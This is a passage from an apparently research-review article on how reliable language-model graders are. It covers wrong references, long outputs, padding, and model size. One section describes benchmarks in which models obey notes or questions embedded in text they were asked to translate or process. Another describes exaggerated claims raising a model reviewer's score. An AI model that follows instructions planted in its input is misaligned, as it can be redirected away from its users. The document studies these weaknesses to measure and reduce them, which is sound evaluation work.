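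Lee and colleagues attribute these failures to what the models learned in training. They collected questions where a grader's own answer differed from the original reference, then replaced the reference with the grader's answer. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared, so the graders could follow a changed reference when it matched their own answer. The drop was also smaller for facts that change quickly, where a model's training is less reliable.

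But disagreement with the grader can't be the whole explanation. The researchers kept a plausible swap only if all thirteen graders had judged it wrong. These references therefore contradicted the graders too, yet Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-30B accepted nearly every answer that matched them. The graders overruled absurd references far more often than believable ones. Similarly, in another test using questions about people, swapping in a celebrity caused a larger drop than swapping in someone obscure, perhaps because a model has enough information about Dwayne Johnson to rule him out as the actor who played the Elephant Man.

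On NQ-Open, GPT-4o's accuracy was 37.3 points lower with randomly swapped references than with the original ones. Telling it to base its verdict solely on the reference reduced that gap to 22.5 points, while asking for step-by-step reasoning widened it to 40.3. With plausible swaps, step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap from 13.0 points to 8.1. The researchers read 50 chains of reasoning in which GPT-4o had moved from a right verdict to a wrong one on a random swap. In every case, it had used its own knowledge to reject the reference.

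A grader that overrules the answer key may give a more accurate mark if the key has a mistake. But if the key contains a fact newer than the grader's training data, overruling it will lead the grader to mark up-to-date answers as wrong.

### Which wrong references do graders follow?

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had financial professionals write 160 business and finance questions with worked answers. They added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, whose reference answers GPT-4 had written. They checked those references before using them and found that 15 of the 40 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning, so faulty references occur in practice as well as in experiments.

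Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then graded the same answers with different references. The figures below are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, for the questions GPT-4o answered correctly.

| Reference shown to the grader | Kappa with human marks |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
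| GPT-4o's answer, which people had marked correct | 0.61 |
| Reference for a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human reference edited to be slightly wrong | 0.21 |

The unrelated distractor in this table, a reference for a different question, made no clear difference to agreement, given margins of error of about 0.08 either way. The hard negative, a reference on the right topic with a wrong final answer, cut agreement by more than half. Most of the extra errors were false alarms, in which the graders rejected correct answers that didn't match the altered reference.

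Any correct answer conflicts with a reference whose final answer is wrong, so a grader that followed the reference perfectly would reject every correct answer and have a kappa close to zero. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the graders were confused. They scored 0.21 because they sometimes passed correct answers anyway. Usually this was a second mistake, such as claiming that the answer and the reference agreed when they didn't, but Krumdick and colleagues also saw graders notice that the reference was wrong and overrule it.

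Graders in *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues) relied too much on a wrong reference, while those in the swapped-reference study (Lee and colleagues) relied on it too little. Much of this apparent conflict comes from how the two studies score a verdict. In the swapped-reference study, a verdict is right if it agrees with the reference the grader was given. In *No Free Labels*, it is right if it agrees with human marks based on a correct reference. Ignoring an unsuitable reference therefore counts against a grader in the swapped-reference study but not in *No Free Labels*.

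The behaviour looks similar in both studies, which share three graders (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B). Many graders set aside a reference that plainly didn't fit the question, but they mostly followed one that was wrong but believable. This pattern is an inference from two different sets of questions and has exceptions. GPT-4o rejected more than a quarter of the answers that matched a plausible swap, and GPT-5 followed even absurd references. Still, the pattern means that false references close to the truth are the most likely to distort a grade. For example, an answer key with one wrong figure is more dangerous than a key with its rows out of order, at least for graders that can spot the mismatch.

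How much a grader relies on a reference also depends on whether it can answer the question itself. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa when scoring single answers was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had got wrong. An expert reference raised these to 0.59 and 0.81, so it helped far more on the questions GPT-4o had got wrong. When GPT-4o used its own wrong answers as references, its agreement with people in pairwise grading fell from 0.30 to 0.16.

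Safety graders depend on prior knowledge in the same way. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 models classify prompts as safe or unsafe, including 194 prompts with slang or events from after July 2024. A note explaining the unfamiliar term raised the graders' average F1 by 0.06. F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of warnings that were right. Notes on regional terms that most of the models probably already knew did not consistently help. When the instructions redefined what counted as unsafe, the graders largely kept to the standard they had learned in training.

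Alloula and colleagues also shuffled the notes so that each prompt came with an explanation of a different term, and accuracy did not drop notably. This is good evidence that irrelevant material often does little harm to a grader, but it seems to conflict with RAGTruth, where an irrelevant source caused many more false alarms.

The difference may depend on what the material is for. A safety grader can ignore a note about an unrelated slang word and still classify the prompt. A grader of short answers can likewise ignore an unsuitable reference if it can answer the question without it. But a grader that has to check every claim against a source can count a claim as an error just because the source doesn't support it, so an irrelevant source can lead it to report more errors. To test this explanation, researchers could give one grader the same answers with the same irrelevant text, labelled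 as the source in one condition and as optional background in the other.

### What happens when a system acts on the complaints

Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when software acts on a grader's complaints. They returned the complaints to the model that had written the answer, told it to revise, and checked the revision without a language model as the judge. For instruction following, they used IFEval, which has requirements a program can check, such as a word limit. For arithmetic, they used an answer key. For HaluEval questions, they compared the revision with the known answer, partly with a small model that tests whether one text follows from another.

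The poorly informed grader did not receive the material that the answer had to be consistent with. On IFEval it received only the response, and on the arithmetic problems only the worked solution. On HaluEval it received the question and the answer but not the supporting passage, much like a grader in a RAG system that does not receive the retrieved documents. The table gives the percentage of requirements met or answers correct after one round of revision.

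| Feedback to the model | IFEval | HaluEval questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Complaints from the poorly informed grader | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Complaints from the informed grader | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| No complaints, only an instruction to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| A correct report of what had failed | 90 | 81 | 91 |

On IFEval, the poorly informed grader's complaints led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331. When the models were told to revise but given no complaints from the grader, they fixed about as many, 98, and broke only 56. Of the 331, the grader had wrongly flagged 185. Edits made for other reasons broke the remaining 146. In a smaller test with three rounds of feedback, the share of requirements met fell after each round, from 85% to 73%, then 71% and 68%.

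In practice, graders rarely see only the response, so the researchers also tested a more realistic version. The grader saw the user's request without any of its requirements about format, length or wording, as if a developer had put those in a separate prompt. Acting on the grader's criticisms still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points, and two repeat runs gave almost the same result.

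The other two tasks provide weaker evidence that the complaints themselves did the harm. On HaluEval, the result was about as bad when the model was told only to revise. On arithmetic, being told only to revise was by far the most harmful feedback, leading the model to spoil 69 of 265 correct solutions. The researchers think that when a task gives instructions, a model can reread them to check its work, but it has nothing new to consult about a finished calculation and so changes things that were right.

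Giving the grader the missing material didn't always make its complaints useful. Even when Gemini 2.5 Flash could see the arithmetic problem, only about 20% of its complaints were right, and the revised solutions were slightly worse than the originals. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader, complaints made with the missing material improved results on all three tasks by about 6 to 16 points, but poorly informed complaints again made all three worse.

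Kumar and colleagues did not repeat the revision test with a wrong source or with a reference summary beside the article. Those conditions also produced many false alarms, so they could plausibly cause similar damage, but how much is unknown.

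## Are graders of long outputs misled more easily?

Developers now use model graders to check research reports, literature surveys and logs of an agent's work, many of them thousands of words long. A grader can misjudge such a text because the task is hard at any length, because the text is long, or because on-topic material that doesn't answer the question misleads it. Researchers have good evidence that graders are unreliable on long outputs, mixed evidence that length is the cause, and very little evidence about the effect of misleading content in those outputs.

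### Agreement with experts on long outputs

Most tests of graders use short answers. Chen and colleagues found that the average answer has 106 tokens in LLMBar and 312 in RewardBench 2. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, came out in June 2026 and has 1,944 items with outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. Experts supplied the verdicts that a grader should match.

Seven models were tested as graders, with and without a rubric or a reference. The table shows the accuracy of one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

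| Task | Average output, in tokens | No help | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, plain text | 18,013 | 0.473 | 0.710 | 0.563 |
| Research reports, original layout | 10,131 | 0.355 | 0.443 | 0.509 |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 28,758 | 0.419 | 0.715 | 0.309 |
| Scientific surveys, content | 28,758 | 0.329 | 0.203 | 0.228 |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | 0.527 | 0.572 | none available |
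| Checking a final answer | 3,053 | 0.709 | 0.690 | 0.823 |
| Medical systematic reviews | 4,764 | 0.411 | 0.389 | 0.444 |

In answer checking, the grader reads a long worked analysis and decides whether its final answer is correct. For the other tasks, accuracy is the share of pairs of outputs that the grader ranks in the same order as the experts. Guessing would score about 0.5, but a grader can score lower without preferring the worse output, because a reply with no usable verdict counts as an error, and so does a tie unless the experts also tied.

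Adding a reference raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on answer checking from 0.709 to 0.823 but lowered it on survey structure from 0.419 to 0.309. The survey figures come from 246 pairs (41 topics with four surveys each), so the drop amounts to 27 pairs. Some of the drop may be due to failed replies, because four surveys run to about 115,000 tokens before the reference is added, and Chen and colleagues report that some prompts exceeded a grader's input limit. GPT-5.2 scored 0.715 on survey structure with a rubric alone, but 0.155 with both a rubric and a reference. A score that far below guessing suggests ties or failed replies more than poor judgement.

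Giving graders a reference raised their average accuracy from 0.526 to 0.587 on the tasks that had one. About three quarters of that gain came from answer checking. The best combination of grader and help, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with a reference, averaged 0.674.

These scores don't show that length is the problem. Creative writing is partly a matter of taste, and judging a systematic review takes medical knowledge, so graders might do badly on short examples of either.

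Another benchmark suggests that long outputs are not always harder to grade. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), Huang, He and colleagues had graders pick the best response to a prompt from candidates averaging about 3,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 was right 74.6% of the time, compared with 72.3% on RewardBench 2, where responses are about a tenth as long. GPT-4o scored 60.9% on the long responses and 64.9% on RewardBench 2. The comparison is rough, because the prompts differ and a quarter of the long items offer only two responses instead of four. For the other long items, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the "best" response, so scores there partly measure agreement with those models.

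The test format mattered more than response length. When GPT-4.1 scored each long response separately, its accuracy dropped from 74.6% to 53.1%. Huang and colleagues attribute such drops to ties, which they counted as errors. Scoring responses separately also produced many ties on short responses.

Logs of an agent's work are another kind of long output. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) had graders decide whether AI agents had completed 292 web tasks, using a log of each agent's steps and the text of the final page. Human experts had judged 92 of the attempts successful. The published rates imply that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 6 of the 200 failures and rejected 42 of the 92 successes. This is the reverse of the pattern in relevance grading, where false acceptances are more common. The graders had no screenshots, so they may have lacked the evidence to confirm some successes.

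### Does length itself cause errors?

Chen and colleagues found that grading accuracy fell with length in only some of their six datasets. They split each dataset into four equal groups by length and had four of the stronger models grade the items without a rubric or a reference. Accuracy generally fell with length for the surveys, answer checking and research reports in their original layout. For plain-text research reports, it was highest in the second-shortest group. It didn't fall for creative writing, where some graders did better on longer pieces, and there was no consistent pattern for systematic reviews.

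Where accuracy did fall, the longer outputs may have been harder to judge for reasons other than their length. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from RAG answers that people had rated as severely ungrounded, moderately ungrounded or fully grounded in their sources. All three graders examined closely agreed less with the human ratings on longer answers. But most short answers had one of the two extreme ratings, while many long ones had the middle rating, which is harder to tell apart from the other two.

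Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as the other two graders on short answers but much worse on long ones, because it rated too many ungrounded answers as fully grounded. These false acceptances became more common as answers grew longer. The data can't show whether the extra text caused them or whether partly ungrounded answers would have passed at any length.

Separating these explanations requires testing the same content at different lengths. Huang and colleagues came close to this with a test that hides errors in long responses. They had Gemini 2.5 write responses to 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o then wrote false statements to fit the surrounding text. The researchers inserted a false statement into one copy of each response and a similar true one in the same place in the other, so the copies were equally long and fluent. A second set of pairs used harmful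 and harmless phrases instead.

GPT-4o detected the errors fairly reliably in responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally declined as responses grew longer. It also detected errors in the middle less reliably than those near the beginning or end. An 8-billion-parameter reward model was less affected by length, though it detected errors near the end more reliably than earlier ones.

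This is good evidence that length can weaken a grader, but it is unclear how much of the effect comes from dilution. Huang and colleagues inserted one statement per 1,000 tokens, and their description doesn't make clear whether each long response contained several errors or appeared in several versions with one error each. Their total of 7,200 pairs fits the second reading exactly. Lengths of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens would give 1 to 8 versions each, or 36 per prompt, and 36 times 100 prompts times two kinds of error is 7,200. If so, the error's share of the text was one eighth as large in the longest responses as in the shortest, and GPT-4o may have given it less weight for that reason. GPT-4o is also several generations old.

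### Long sources, short answers

LongRewardBench varies the length of the source document rather than the length of the outputs being graded. Tang, Ji and colleagues built it from existing collections of questions about long documents (*LongRM*, 2025). A grader reads the question, the document and two or more answers, then picks or ranks the answers. The labels come from automatic measures, such as how many word sequences a summary shares with a known good one, so some are probably wrong.

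In a 2025 test by Tang and colleagues, one 70-billion-parameter grader was right almost every time on questions about documents under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, all four graders in the test scored below 50%, the score expected from guessing. On a reasoning task with 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B scored zero. Guessing can't produce that result, so the model was probably giving unusable replies, which Tang and colleagues often saw with long inputs.

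Newer graders do much better. In November 2026, Subramanian tested a range of current models on pairs of answers from LongRewardBench. The table shows accuracy by source length for the 216 pairs that fitted within the limits of the smallest grader, Kev-4B. Kev-4B has 4 billion parameters and outputs a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. GPT-5.6 ran without step-by-step reasoning, and Opus 5.5 ran with it.

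| Grader | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% |
| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 44.4% |
| Number of pairs | 59 | 59 | 48 | 41 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 averaged 81.0% and showed no steady decline with length, while Kev-4B fell from 78.0% to 44.4%. Most of Kev-4B's drop came between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The pairs differ from one length to the next, so the longer ones could be harder for reasons other than length. However, GPT-5.6 and Haiku did slightly better at 8,000 tokens than at 4,000.

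The last column covers only nine pairs, too few to support conclusions. One verdict changes a score by 11 points, and Kev-4B's 44.4% is four correct out of nine. The full sample contained only 17 pairs at that length, and Kev-4B could not accept eight of them.

A strong grader can therefore judge answers about a long source without a clear loss of accuracy. This agrees with the buried-source test, in which a grader kept most of the benefit of having the true source when it was placed among ten irrelevant documents. But finding the relevant part of a long source differs from judging a long report, where every section could affect the grade.

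### One altered sentence in related or unrelated text

In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) varied the topic of the text around an error. They took the middle sentence of a Wikipedia article and changed its meaning by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name. They then placed up to nine sentences before it and up to nine after it, using either the article's own sentences or consecutive sentences from a random article. Seven models scored how similar each text was in meaning to its unaltered version, from 0 to 100.

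Unrelated surrounding text raised the score in 19 of 21 combinations of model and type of change, by up to 9.7 points, so graders were harsher, on average, when the surrounding text was on topic. In the researchers' example, the altered sentence states that Chicago's O'Hare airport is not busier than Midway. This conflicts with the original article, which describes O'Hare as an airline hub. In an article about the film *Goodfellas*, the sentence conflicts with nothing, and it hardly matters which airport is busier.

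Aksoy and colleagues had considered the opposite possibility, that related text would lead a grader to dismiss the altered sentence as a small slip, much as readers can miss an error that fits its surroundings. The results favour the idea that on-topic text exposes contradictions. Unrelated text raised scores most for "not", the change most likely to contradict the sentences around it. But the experiment can't rule out that graders simply gave less weight to a sentence unrelated to the rest.

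Related text did not hide the error in this experiment, but that result is weak evidence about distractors in long reports. The related sentences were true and belonged in the article, so they were not distractors. The grader also had both the original and altered texts, so it could find the change by comparing them. The longest documents had 19 sentences, about a page, far shorter than the outputs in LongJudgeBench.

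There is also no correct similarity score, and Aksoy and colleagues measured how scores moved without judging whether they were right. All seven models gave higher scores to longer documents, which is reasonable because one altered sentence is a smaller part of a longer text. If a 19-sentence document lost credit only for its altered sentence, and every sentence had equal weight, the score would be about 95 out of 100.

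Even so, the choice of grader matters if software passes any text above a fixed score. With "not" inserted in one sentence of a 15- to 19-sentence document, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of pairs a score of 90 or more, while GPT-4o gave only 16% a score that high.

The position of the error made little difference to most models' scores. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 were the exceptions, scoring a text up to 5.3 and 6.0 points lower, respectively, when the altered sentence was in the first half. Gemma's largest gap shrank from 6.0 points to 0.9 when the descriptions of each score range were removed from the prompt.

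### Adding empty or foreign text to long reports

A more direct approach is to add useless text to a report and see whether its grade rises. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, did this with 30 financial research reports written by AI agents. They made each report 40% longer, either by adding text from another field of research or by repeating its own paragraphs. Two graders, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, then scored from 0 to 100 how completely the report covered a list of required analyses.

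Grading the same report twice can give different scores, so Wang and colleagues compared the padded reports' scores with those from a second grading of the originals. The table shows the change in points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Added text | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) |
| Repeated paragraphs | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |

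Neither kind of padding detectably raised scores, though with 30 reports the test can only rule out gains above about 3 points. Across all 980 reports, longer ones scored higher. The trend in DeepSeek's scores predicts 3.1 extra points for a report that is 40% longer. That is just inside the interval for unrelated text, so the test doesn't quite rule out that the grader gives higher scores for length alone. The trend could equally arise because longer reports contain more of the required analyses.

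The graders did respond to missing content. When the researchers deleted every passage that addressed one of the required questions, DeepSeek's score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-6-luna's fell from 0.57 to 0.19. Scores for questions that shared none of the deleted text hardly changed.

The method of grading may explain some of this resistance. For each required question, the grader first selected the passages that addressed it, then answered yes-or-no checks and cited a passage for every yes. It would rarely select padding about another field, but it might select on-topic filler, which would mention the right company and subject. Wang and colleagues list the fact that they did not test on-topic filler among the limits of their study.

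An older test in *LongEval* (2025) replaced between 10% and 90% of the sections in model-written papers with sections from other model-written texts, instead of adding text. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, gave lower scores overall as the share of foreign sections rose. Because each swap also removed a section that belonged in the paper, the lower scores could reflect the missing material as much as the foreign text. The test also did not compare foreign sections on similar topics with sections on distant ones.

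*Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) tests something closer to on-topic filler. The researchers exaggerated a research article's contributions by adding sentences without data to its abstract and conclusion. A model reviewer's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.4, but the test used one article and five gradings of each version, too few to separate a 2.6-point rise from ordinary variation. The researchers also did not try neutral sentences of the same length, so the rise could come from the flattering tone or from the extra text.

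Two cases from LongJudgeBench most clearly show long, on-topic outputs misleading a grader. The first is the computational chemistry report described earlier, which barely addresses the user's actual problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. In the second, a user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a data-transfer technique that Anthropic had recently released. The response, about 14,000 tokens long, mostly described a different streaming feature of Anthropic's software. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and gave the response 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

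The second response resembles the near misses in LLMBar because it answers a neighbouring question at length. But Chen and colleagues picked both cases to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often this happens. The cases also don't show what caused the high scores. Qwen3-Max might give around 9 to most research reports, good or bad, or it might have confused the two streaming features just as easily in a single paragraph.

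None of these experiments compares on-topic with unrelated filler of equal length inside a long output, so the effect of topical closeness there remains unmeasured. It can't be inferred from short texts, where the results are mixed. Graders often chose a response that answered a neighbouring question well in LLMBar, but they were stricter about an altered sentence when the text around it was on topic. A direct test could separate topic from length, as MUDDLE does, by adding equal amounts of on-topic or unrelated filler to the same incomplete report and comparing the grades.

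## Do larger models resist better, and does resistance carry over between tasks?

Some results seem to favour larger models. GPT-4o was harder to mislead with inserted query words than the models tested alongside it, and a 4-billion-parameter grader lost accuracy on longer sources while GPT-5.6 showed no steady decline. But the models in these comparisons came from different developers or generations, as did the three in MUDDLE, where the evidence of harm from hard negatives was much stronger for gpt-5-mini than for the other two. Isolating the effect of size would require comparing models that differ in little else.

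### Larger graders and newer releases

Yang and colleagues came close to this in July 2026. They tested four graders from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, since moving to a newer release is another way to upgrade a grader. All eight judged the replies in LLMBar and three other datasets. PandaLM has pairs of replies to a broad range of instructions, Chatbot Arena has pairs that members of the public voted on, and the last dataset has 200 answers to technical questions, which the grader scores one at a time on a three-level scale.

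| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best grader tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 0.463 | 0.678 | GLM-5.1, 0.900 |
| PandaLM | 0.779 | 0.769 | MiniMax-M2.7, 0.857 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.625 | 0.688 | mimo-v2-pro, 0.742 |
| Technical questions | 0.595 | 0.530 | GLM-5.1, 0.680 |

(GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro come from other developers and served as reference points.)

Size helped most on LLMBar, where the smallest grader did no better than guessing. About 70% of the total gain there came from the first step up in size, to Qwen3-4B, which scored 0.617. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only the steps from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena stayed significant after correction for multiple tests. The MiniMax updates changed accuracy by at most 0.022 on the three pairwise datasets.

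LLMBar mixes 319 near misses with 100 ordinary pairs, so its overall score doesn't show where the gain came from. The near misses probably account for most of it, because Qwen3-1.7B did as well as Qwen3-32B on PandaLM's ordinary pairs. Noisy labels may explain the lack of progress on the technical questions, where the best grader agreed with the labels slightly more than people did (a kappa of 0.620 against 0.562). They don't explain the lack of progress on PandaLM, where the best grader had a kappa of 0.753 and people had 0.920.

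Qwen3-32B trailed GLM-5.1 by 22 points on LLMBar, a gap as large as the one between the smallest and largest Qwen3 graders. Qwen3-32B and GLM-5.1 differ in developer, design and training as well as size. GLM-5.1 also did not lead on every dataset, as three different graders came first across the four.

Position bias and verbosity bias were both weaker in the better graders, but neither disappeared. Swapping the order of the replies changed 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts on LLMBar and 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax graders' verdicts. Across the eight graders, accuracy and the share of changed verdicts correlated at −0.957. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because when two verdicts on the same pair contradict each other, one must be wrong. A grader that changes 32% of its verdicts therefore can't average more than 84% accuracy over both orders.

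To test for verbosity bias, the researchers added a fixed string of harmless padding. They measured a bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax graders. Because the padding was generic, the test measures resistance to empty text more than resistance to hard negatives.

Running a small grader several times didn't make up for its size. A single verdict from Qwen3-1.7B was right for 46.3% of LLMBar pairs, and a majority vote of five verdicts was right for 48.2%. Voting corrects mistakes only if they are at least partly independent, but the correlation between errors in repeated runs was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 graders.

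Yang and colleagues also had two graders debate each pair for up to three rounds. Qwen3-4B reached 0.897 when it debated GLM-5.1, but GLM-5.1 scored 0.900 alone, so the stronger grader may simply have won the debates. The software also counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for reply A and didn't record how often this happened, so the researchers don't credit the gain to the debate.

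### Capability and missing evidence

Near misses test whether a grader makes good use of the information it has. Kumar and colleagues studied graders when information was missing. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge 1,100 claims with and without the document that should support them, and look for errors in 300 RAGTruth answers with and without the source. Opus 4.8 costs about 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash per input token and 10 times as much per output token. The table gives the range across the three graders.

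| Measure | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy on claims | 0.565 to 0.587 | 0.775 to 0.795 |
| F1 on RAGTruth errors | 0.185 to 0.217 | 0.336 to 0.476 |
| Text wrongly flagged in error-free answers | 73% to 80% | 25% to 57% |

F1 here measures the overlap between the text a grader flagged and the text people marked as wrong. Opus 4.8 scored 0.217 without the source, well below the lowest score with it.

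The example of the second storey shows why a better grader can't close this gap. The reply that the passages give no way to work out a cost is right if they are silent about cost and wrong if one of them gives a price range. A grader that receives only the reply has the same prompt in both cases, so it flags the reply with the same probability, p. Its balanced accuracy over the two cases is

½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½

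for any value of p. More skill changes p, but it can't make p differ between the two cases.

Real scores are slightly above one half because a grader can use other information, such as facts from its training or contradictions within the answer. A larger model may know more facts, so capability helps a little. But knowing what building work usually costs would not tell a grader what three particular passages contained. Kumar and colleagues also caution that three similar scores show a plateau among these graders but don't establish a limit for all graders.

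Capability may still help against distractors. They usually pose a different problem, in which the prompt contains the evidence and the model has to use it while ignoring something else. On LLMBar, where the grader has the instruction and both replies, accuracy ranged from 0.463 to 0.900. The RAGTruth scores also spread further apart once the graders had the source, though the scores on claims did not. Kumar and colleagues tried a wrong source with only one grader, so they can't show whether a stronger grader would have raised fewer false alarms.

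Llama-3.1-8B answered 31.6% of HaluEval questions correctly with no supplied material, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 44.6%. With the right material, they reached 92.6% and 94.8%. With irrelevant material from another question, they fell to 20.0% and 20.4%, which cut Haiku's lead from 13 points to 0.4. One possible reason is that both models relied on the supplied text instead of their memory, which reduces accuracy more for a model that remembers more.

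### When larger models follow the wrong instruction

A distractor can also pull a model towards the wrong action. A user might ask for a translation of a draft that still contains an editor's note to revise a paragraph, or a line copied from a web form specifying an output format. The model should treat these instructions as part of the text. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark for this problem, DistractionIF, in *The Curse of Helpfulness* and found that larger models can do worse on it.

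Each DistractionIF item pairs one task, such as translating or extracting names, with a reference text that contains three distracting notes. The notes come from a pool of more than 40 kinds and are worded as casual remarks, reminders or leftovers from software. GPT-4o graded each output on five yes-or-no criteria (one for the task, one for each note and one for format), and an output passed only if it met all five.

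With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the average pass rate fell from 65.97% for Qwen3-0.6B to 37.6% for Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-8B averaged 59.1% before a training experiment, which would put most of the fall above 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-235B also differs in design from the two smaller models. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters (about 22 billion) for each token, while the smaller models are dense, meaning they use all of them. Proprietary models, many of them presumably large, generally did better than the rest, though none resisted the notes completely.

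Su and colleagues looked for a cause in perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a text. They took 131 items on which Qwen3-235B had failed every criterion, and divided the perplexity of its failed output by that of a correct one:

margin = perplexity(distracted output) / perplexity(correct output)

A high ratio means the model assigns a much lower probability to the distracted output than to the correct one. The ratio was 2.24 for Qwen3-0.6B and 1.30 for Qwen3-32B. The researchers conclude that the distinction between the two behaviours shrinks as models get larger.

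The choice of texts weakens this conclusion. Qwen3-235B wrote all the distracted outputs, while a Google model wrote the correct ones. Larger Qwen3 models may resemble Qwen3-235B more closely in style, which would lower the ratio even if size had no effect on distraction. A fairer comparison would have one model write both kinds of output.

A small model may also pass because it can't act on the notes. A model has to recognize that a remark buried in an email is a request before it can obey it, so some of the apparent resistance could be a failure to understand. Researchers could check this by giving small models the same requests openly. If a model still couldn't follow a request, its success on the benchmark would be weak evidence that it can ignore one.

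Evidence from a related task is mixed. *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on rewriting, proofreading, translating or restyling a text that is itself a task, such as a maths problem. A distracted model solves the problem instead of, say, translating it. The benchmark has 20 combinations of instruction and text, with 100 items each.

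Llama 3.1 70B did at least as well as Llama 3.1 8B in all 20 combinations, averaging 44% accuracy compared with 16%. But GPT-4o did no better than the cheaper GPT-4o-mini in 19 of the 20, averaging 47% compared with 56%. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 46%, slightly more than Llama 3.1 70B, which is ten times its size. All of these models are now several generations old.

GPT-4o scored between 0% and 7% on the hardest combinations, in which the text was a passage followed by a question about it. It usually failed because it answered the question. Answering questions is useful in most conversations, which may be why a more capable model does not necessarily do better here.

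### Rejecting wrong options and judging conduct

A model that is good at finding right answers may still be bad at rejecting wrong ones. In *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding*, Tang, Sundar and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 10,576 questions from five exams, including the SAT, the GRE and the TOEFL. They gave models a wrong multiple-choice option with a rationale for it and asked them to accept or reject the option, scoring zero if they accepted it.

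GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 performed notably worse than when they worked towards the correct answer. With step-by-step prompting, they had answered 86.5% and 82.1% of the GRE's sentence-equivalence questions correctly, respectively. Failures clustered at the second of three reasoning steps, where a model has to check an option against the exact wording of the text. Partly true options were especially harmful to performance.

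This task resembles grading, since the model has to judge someone else's answer. Every option in the test was wrong, so a model that rejected everything would get full marks. The test therefore measures how often models accept wrong answers, but not how often they reject correct ones. Tang and colleagues scored the reasoning steps with several measures of overlap and similarity, but scored the wrong options by accept-or-reject decisions, so the size of the drop between the two parts is hard to interpret. The six models tested also don't include two sizes from the same family.

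Irrelevant text can shift a model's moral judgements. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) put short stories in front of moral choices. Ten stories were unpleasant, such as one about a drunk stranger grabbing your sleeve outside a station, ten were neutral, such as one about brushing your hair after a party, and ten were pleasant. The main test used 687 choices with a clearly better option, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, that a model gave to the option that follows a common moral rule.

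| Model | No story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 48.6 | 49.4 | 49.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 91.1 | 91.1 | 77.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64.9 | 65.9 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 80.8 | 71.3 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 95.7 | 90.4 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

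The neutral stories separate the effect of tone from the effect of extra text. Llama 3.2 3B lost about 30 points with an unpleasant story and about 20 with a neutral one, so most of its drop was not due to unpleasantness. Qwen3 4B lost about 12 points with an unpleasant story and none with a neutral one.

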